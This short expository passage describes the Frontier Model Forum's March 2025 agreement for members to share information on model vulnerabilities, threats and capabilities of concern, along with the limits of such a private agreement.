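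In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A member could use it to warn the others that a model had done unexpectedly well on a hazardous task, or to explain how it tests for that ability. But a private agreement cannot permit companies to share classified or export-controlled material, and members can exchange warnings without running the same tests.
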